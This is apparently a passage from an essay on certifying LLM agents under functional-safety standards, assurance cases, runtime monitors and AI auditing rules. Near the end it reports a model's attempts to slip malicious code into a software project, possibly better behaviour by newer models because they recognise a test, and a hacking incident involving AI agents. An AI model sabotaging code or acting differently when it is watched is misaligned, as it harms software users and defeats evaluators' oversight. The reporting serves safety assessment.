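| 5. The enforcement software is correct and sees every action | a machine-checked proof and a lock that accepts only signed commands | a mechanical key opens the drawer | reduced: the ward keeps the key in a logged cabinet |
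| 6. A blocked robot ends up in a safe state | a backward search from the waiting bays | staff park beds in the bays | open |

The last row blocks approval because the search proves that the robot can reach a bay but assumes that the bay is empty, and ward staff know that it won't always be. The hospital could fence off the bays or give the robot a second place to wait, but the developer would then have to rerun the search.

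*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score for such a table, called a Baconian probability. It gives the number of resolved defeaters and the total, here 5|6 if the accepted doubt counts as resolved. The score doesn't measure how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, so a developer can inflate it with trivial objections. Adding ten that have easy answers would turn 5|6 into 15|16 without resolving the doubt about beds in the bays.

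### How doubt adds up

Suppose the assessor is 95% sure of each sub-claim. Let cᵢ be the confidence in premise i. Whatever the relations between the doubts,

P(all six premises hold) ≥ 1 − [(1 − c₁) + … + (1 − c₆)] = 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 70%

If each of six premises has a 95% probability of being true and the doubts about them are independent, the probability that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. It reaches 95% only if all the doubts have the same cause, so that the premises are either all true or all false. An assessor who wants to guarantee 95% for the whole argument needs more than 99% for each premise.

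These percentages measure how sure the assessor is that each premise is true, whereas the first version of the sum added harm rates per delivery.

A perfect proof of premise 1 would raise the floor from 70% to 75%. Halving the doubt about the rules, the world model and the predicates would raise it to 77.5% without any proof.

Nobody measured the 95%, so the arithmetic makes guesses look precise. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves it to practitioners to propose thresholds for each system. The calculation is still useful for checking consistency, because a supplier who is "fairly sure" of each of six separate claims cannot be "very sure" that all of them hold.

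### Safety functions and integrity levels

Assessors of machines mostly work with IEC 61508, a standard for safety systems that use electronics or software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it, and it applies across industries, many of which have their own version. Yang and colleagues call it "ISO 61508" and describe it as a standard for factory robots. They have someone who can read logic check every formula because they think the standard requires that much care.

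The standard's basic unit is the safety function, which detects a dangerous condition and brings the machine to a safe state. For example, the delivery robot could have a safety function that stops its wheels if anyone is closer than 50 centimetres. Engineers derive a safety integrity level (SIL) from the risk that the function has to reduce. The SIL limits how often the function may fail dangerously. These are the limits for functions in frequent or continuous use.

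| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

For hardware, engineers calculate the failure rate from data on how often relays and chips break. This doesn't work for software, which doesn't wear out but fails every time an input triggers a fault. IEC 61508 therefore also requires systematic development. The team must write down requirements, trace each one to the code and the tests, review every change and have independent people assess the result, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). The 2010 edition lists formal methods among its techniques and, from SIL 2 upwards, advises against using AI to correct faults.

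A language model fits neither half of this scheme, because nobody has failure data for it like those for a relay or can trace a requirement to particular weights. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railways, reports that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80% to 99%, far short of what the levels require. The comparison is loose because accuracy is measured per image and a SIL is defined by failures per hour. But a camera system that judges ten images a second with 99% accuracy makes 360 errors an hour. Even if nearly all of them are harmless or corrected by the next image, the rest are unlikely to occur less than once in a million hours.

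The identity check on the delivery robot also looks weaker on this scale than it does as a percentage. Let 20 robots, running day and night, share the hospital's 100,000 deliveries. Each robot visits a wrong patient 25 times a year, and its scanner accepts one in 200 of them:

25 × 0.005 ÷ 8,760 hours = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour

This rate is too high even for SIL 1. IEC 61508 has another table in which one failure in 200 demands would count as SIL 2, but that table is for functions needed at most once a year, so it does not apply here. Adding the date-of-birth check lowers the rate to 7 × 10⁻⁸, in the range of SIL 3, if the two checks fail independently. If the date-of-birth check also fails in a tenth of the cases where the scanner wrongly accepts, the rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, or SIL 1. Engineers who assess machinery commonly assume that about this fraction of failures share a cause,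 so SIL 1 is the realistic rating.

### Inside or outside the safety function

The planned specification ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, outlined in DIN's *Artificial intelligence – Functional safety and AI systems*, covers three ways to combine AI with functional safety. Engineers can use AI within a safety function, protect an AI system with a safety function that contains no AI, or use AI to design and verify safety functions. People who build LLM agents disagree mainly about whether using AI within a safety function is acceptable.

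The cautious position is to keep the LLM out of the safety system. *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), an article in the trade magazine EHS Today, takes this position. The LLM may choose where the robot goes, but a laser scanner and a rated controller stop the wheels when someone is too close, whatever the LLM proposes. Engineers can certify those parts with methods they have used for decades, and the hospital can change its LLM without changing them. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) keeps this division but uses an LLM at the design stage to help turn the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 into rules, for instance that the robot must reach a safe state before an operator can cross the remaining distance. A deterministic program makes the safety decisions during operation.

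This position does not cover harm that comes from the task itself. A robot can bring Anna's medicine to Ben at walking pace with its speed limiter working perfectly, and a light curtain cannot detect a refund to the wrong account. Most software agents have no physical stop to certify, and their dangerous conditions consist entirely of facts about orders, owners and approvals.

The other position is therefore that constraints on the AI's own decisions should count toward certification. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a formal monitor called FAME can count as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in cars. The monitor detects failures that the AI component does not signal and triggers a safe state, and the safety case depends on the monitor. By the same reasoning, a supplier could ask an assessor to accept the rule G (release → checked) as a safety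 function of the delivery robot.

This position doesn't cover anything the monitor can't detect or nobody wrote down. The credit is also limited by the quality of the predicates. If `checked` comes from a barcode reader with a known failure rate, the rule is an ordinary safety function with an unusual condition, and an assessor can rate it much like a light curtain. If a vision-language model decides whether the patient has been identified, the AI is part of the safety function, however small and well proved the monitor is. The two camps are therefore closer than their slogans suggest. Neither gives any credit for the LLM's good behaviour, and they differ over which sensors and programs may supply the facts.

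A sensible design for the hospital combines a rated stop against collisions with a monitor for wrong releases. The monitor takes its inputs from simple devices wherever possible. An assessor would certify the stop under existing standards. For the monitor, the hospital would have to rely on its own assurance case, at least until standards for AI in functional safety are finished.

### Robots and machinery

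The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, assumes that a robot is safe when it stands still without power. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) show how much certified parts can achieve when this assumption fails. The Siemens researchers put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell, where it picked up small cubes. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a fail-safe controller sent a stop command by radio when anyone broke the beam.

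Engineers divide such a safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction, and add up the failure rates. In a Siemens reference design of the same class, detection fails dangerously at 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and evaluation at 5.00 × 10⁻⁹. Together they use about 6% of the SIL 3 limit, which leaves the rest for the reaction. In that design, two contactors cut the power. A walking humanoid would fall over if its power were cut, so it has to keep balancing with software that nobody has rated. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim SIL 3 for the complete function. They also built an obstacle stop with the robot's own laser sensor, but didn't count it towards the safety rating because they couldn't establish its failure rate or its independence. There is still no safety standard for industrial humanoids.

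The wheeled delivery robot is easier to certify because it can stop by cutting the power to its wheels. In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, which will apply from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess machine-learning components that have self-evolving behaviour and perform safety functions. A manufacturer can avoid that requirement by keeping the LLM out of the safety functions, so the cautious approach also has a commercial advantage.

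Standards work on AI in functional safety is unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report that describes methods but sets no requirements, which are to come in TS 22440. The comment period on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a committee draft with examples of application, closed in April 2026. A separate draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence – Testing of AI – Part 3* (2026), gives guidance on verifying and validating AI systems, including with formal methods.

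### Aircraft

Aviation authorities have certified software the longest, and they don't assign it a failure rate. DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA issued in 2011, sorts software into levels by the worst consequence of a failure. Developers have to meet 71 objectives for Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, and 26 for Level D. The Level A objectives cover planning, requirements, coding, testing and records. The supplement DO-333 lets developers use formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests.

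A monitor for an LLM agent would suit this scheme well because it is small, its requirements are formulas, and DO-333 allows a proof to count as verification evidence. The LLM itself would not, because DO-178C calls for every piece of code to trace back to a requirement and every requirement to a test. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working on a companion standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which focuses on models that do not change after training.

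The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024 and followed it with a first regulatory proposal in November 2025. The guidance covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, but not AI that acts on its own. Under this approach, an LLM that suggests a diversion airport to the pilots is much nearer to approval than one that flies the aircraft there itself.

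### Road vehicles

Car makers use several standards side by side. As *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains, ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448 adds cases where a function falls short without a fault, such as when a camera works as designed but can't recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while the complete vehicle function and all ordinary software remain under ISO 26262. If a monitor checks the manoeuvres an LLM proposes, the LLM would fall under ISO/PAS 8800 and the monitor under ISO 26262.

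The division leaves a gap in how safety targets are set. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 starts from measurable targets for the AI component, such as a permitted error rate, and that someone must already have derived these from the risk acceptable for the whole vehicle. The older standards don't provide that derivation for cars that drive themselves while a person stands by to take over. A developer can therefore meet every target and still not know whether the targets were strict enough. ISO/PAS 8800 is also still changing. *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026), a list of new projects, includes proposals from February 2026 for separate parts on concepts and on general requirements.

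UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists the topics and pitfalls that the case must address, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or a failure rate. This makes it the closest existing match for the deployment argument. However, much depends on how hard the assessor looks for defeaters.

### Medical devices and business software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed process for regulating software that keeps changing. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the likely effects on patients. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works for a model that its maker retrains on new scans in a known way. It fits less well when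 an outside supplier replaces the LLM in a product, because the manufacturer can't describe in advance how the new model will differ. The delivery robot may not even count as a medical device, since it transports medicines and doesn't diagnose or treat anyone.

No authority has to approve an agent that issues refunds, so companies rely on voluntary schemes. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. It gives companies a list of questions but no pass mark. In early 2026, NIST also began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including how an agent proves its identity and authority. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measures that could be used in a functional-safety analysis, such as the rate of unsafe actions, whether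 the agent waits for confirmation and whether a person can interrupt it.

AIUC-1 certifies LLM agents themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering that pairs it with SOC 2, an established examination in which accountants check a company's controls over data and security. Testers attack the agent and repeat the tests every quarter. The result covers the company's controls and the agent's behaviour under those tests, but includes neither a failure rate that a machinery assessor could use in a SIL calculation nor proof that the agent obeys a particular rule. A bank that wants to know whether every refund comes after authentication would also need that proof from the supplier.

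### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Providers must run a risk-management process, control the quality of training data, keep logs and technical documentation, and let people oversee and stop the system. They must also assess conformity before sale and monitor the system afterwards. The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), certain high-risk systems have until December 2027, and those built into regulated products have until August 2028. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the first deadline as 2 December 2027 and reports that the duties themselves haven't changed. Chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI since 2 August 2026.

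Many constrained agents will fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. The Act lists eight high-risk areas, including employment, education and access to essential services. These cover an agent that decides whether someone is creditworthy but not one that refunds shoes, even if it can empty a customer's account by mistake. For products, the high-risk label depends on whether the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and whether the product needs an outside assessment. A separately rated stop around the LLM can therefore also affect which law applies.

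### When the model changes

An LLM may be replaced several times during the life of a hospital robot. The hospital needs a certificate that remains valid through some of these replacements, but a certificate that remained valid through all of them would not protect patients. Certification regimes differ on which replacements invalidate the certificate.

| Regime | What happens when the developer changes the LLM |
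|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | engineers analyse the impact and repeat the affected steps; if the LLM cannot influence the safety function, its rating stands |
| EU machinery rules | a change that adds a hazard or raises a risk enough to need new protective measures makes whoever carries it out responsible for a new assessment |
| DO-178C | developers analyse the change and verify everything it affects again |
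| UL 4600 | the developer updates the safety case, with data from operation |
| FDA | no new application if the authorised plan covers the change; otherwise the manufacturer has to check whether it needs one |
| EU AI Act | a substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider specified the change in the original one |
| AIUC-1 | the next quarterly test covers the new model |

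In all but the last, someone has to judge whether a change matters. Showing that the safety function hasn't changed isn't enough, because a new LLM can still send the delivery robot to the wrong patients more often.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose to base that judgement on continuous measurement. Certification defines a region B of acceptable system states, including the conditions under which the tests took place. If S(t) describes the system at time t, its deviation is the distance to the nearest point of B:

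Δ(t) = inf { ‖S(t) − b‖ : b in B }

The deviation is zero inside the region and triggers a prescribed response when it exceeds a set margin. Eide and Holt concede that nobody can compute the deviation as one number, so in practice the operator tracks several indicators. For the robot, these might be the rate of wrong visits, the share of refused scans and the number of blocked commands per day.

The most useful part of the proposal distinguishes a changed system from a changed environment. If a new LLM raises the robot's error rate, the operator restricts what the robot may do or tests it again. If the same robot moves to a children's ward, its certificate still describes the old setting. Restricting the robot wouldn't fix that, so Eide and Holt call for recertifying it under the new conditions or narrowing the description of where the certificate applies. For models that change constantly,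 they suggest measuring deviation against a set of approved changes, like the FDA's plans.

Wybe Labs, the company behind the design, also wants the worst confirmed behaviour, rather than the average, to set the limits. An isolated bad reading has no effect until a second one or an investigation confirms it. Otherwise faulty sensors would gradually shut down every robot, because no later success can erase a terrible reading. After recertification, the old worst result no longer sets the limits, but the confirmed failure becomes a compulsory test case. Assessors have yet to adopt the design. Someone would also have to set its thresholds, and a hospital with three robots will wait a long time to see a rare failure twice.

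### The dispute over who certifies

In 2026 the debate about certification moved from engineers to governments and came to focus on the companies that build the largest models. On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed an accord at the White House. It has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

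Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could fulfil it with assessments of very different rigour. An assessor might review controls it helped design. She runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may offer them, but the gap she describes is real.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California's Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for independent verification organisations. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the laws cover. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would give California its own rules while national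 and international standards are still developing.

Evaluators' independence also depends on who pays for their work. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents. The investigators worked with a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. An outside investigator may therefore be unable to afford the work without help from the company under investigation, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either produce the safety evidence or choose who does.

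An independent assessor could still be unsure what the evidence means. Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*, describes how the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both replayed an incident in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, and newer Anthropic models in at most 13%. The newer models may have behaved better because they recognised a test. Anthropic doubted this, but the institute considered it an open question because those models mention being tested far more often. The transcripts would not settle the question for an assessor deciding whether to grant a certificate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes more generally that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know.

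Formal methods partly solve this problem, because anyone can rerun a proof and get the same result. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls for public, standardised tests that include formal checks. Taylor heads an AI company and earlier set up the US government's centre for AI standards. An outsider could confirm in an afternoon that the proof for a constrained agent's monitor is valid, without paying the developer or trusting its auditors. Any remaining disagreement would then mainly concern the formulas, the sensors and the ward.

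Those matters are also outside the scope of an audit of a model developer. The accord deals with controls at companies such as Google, and California's laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Checking those controls would not reveal beds parked in a robot's waiting bay. Brinsa argues that approval should cover a particular combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls, and should be reopened when any of them changes. For the hospital, the certificate would name the LLM's version, the robot's five commands, the monitor and the ward. If someone later gave the same LLM a sixth command that changes a dose in the pharmacy's database, the approval would lapse, even though the robot had not changed.
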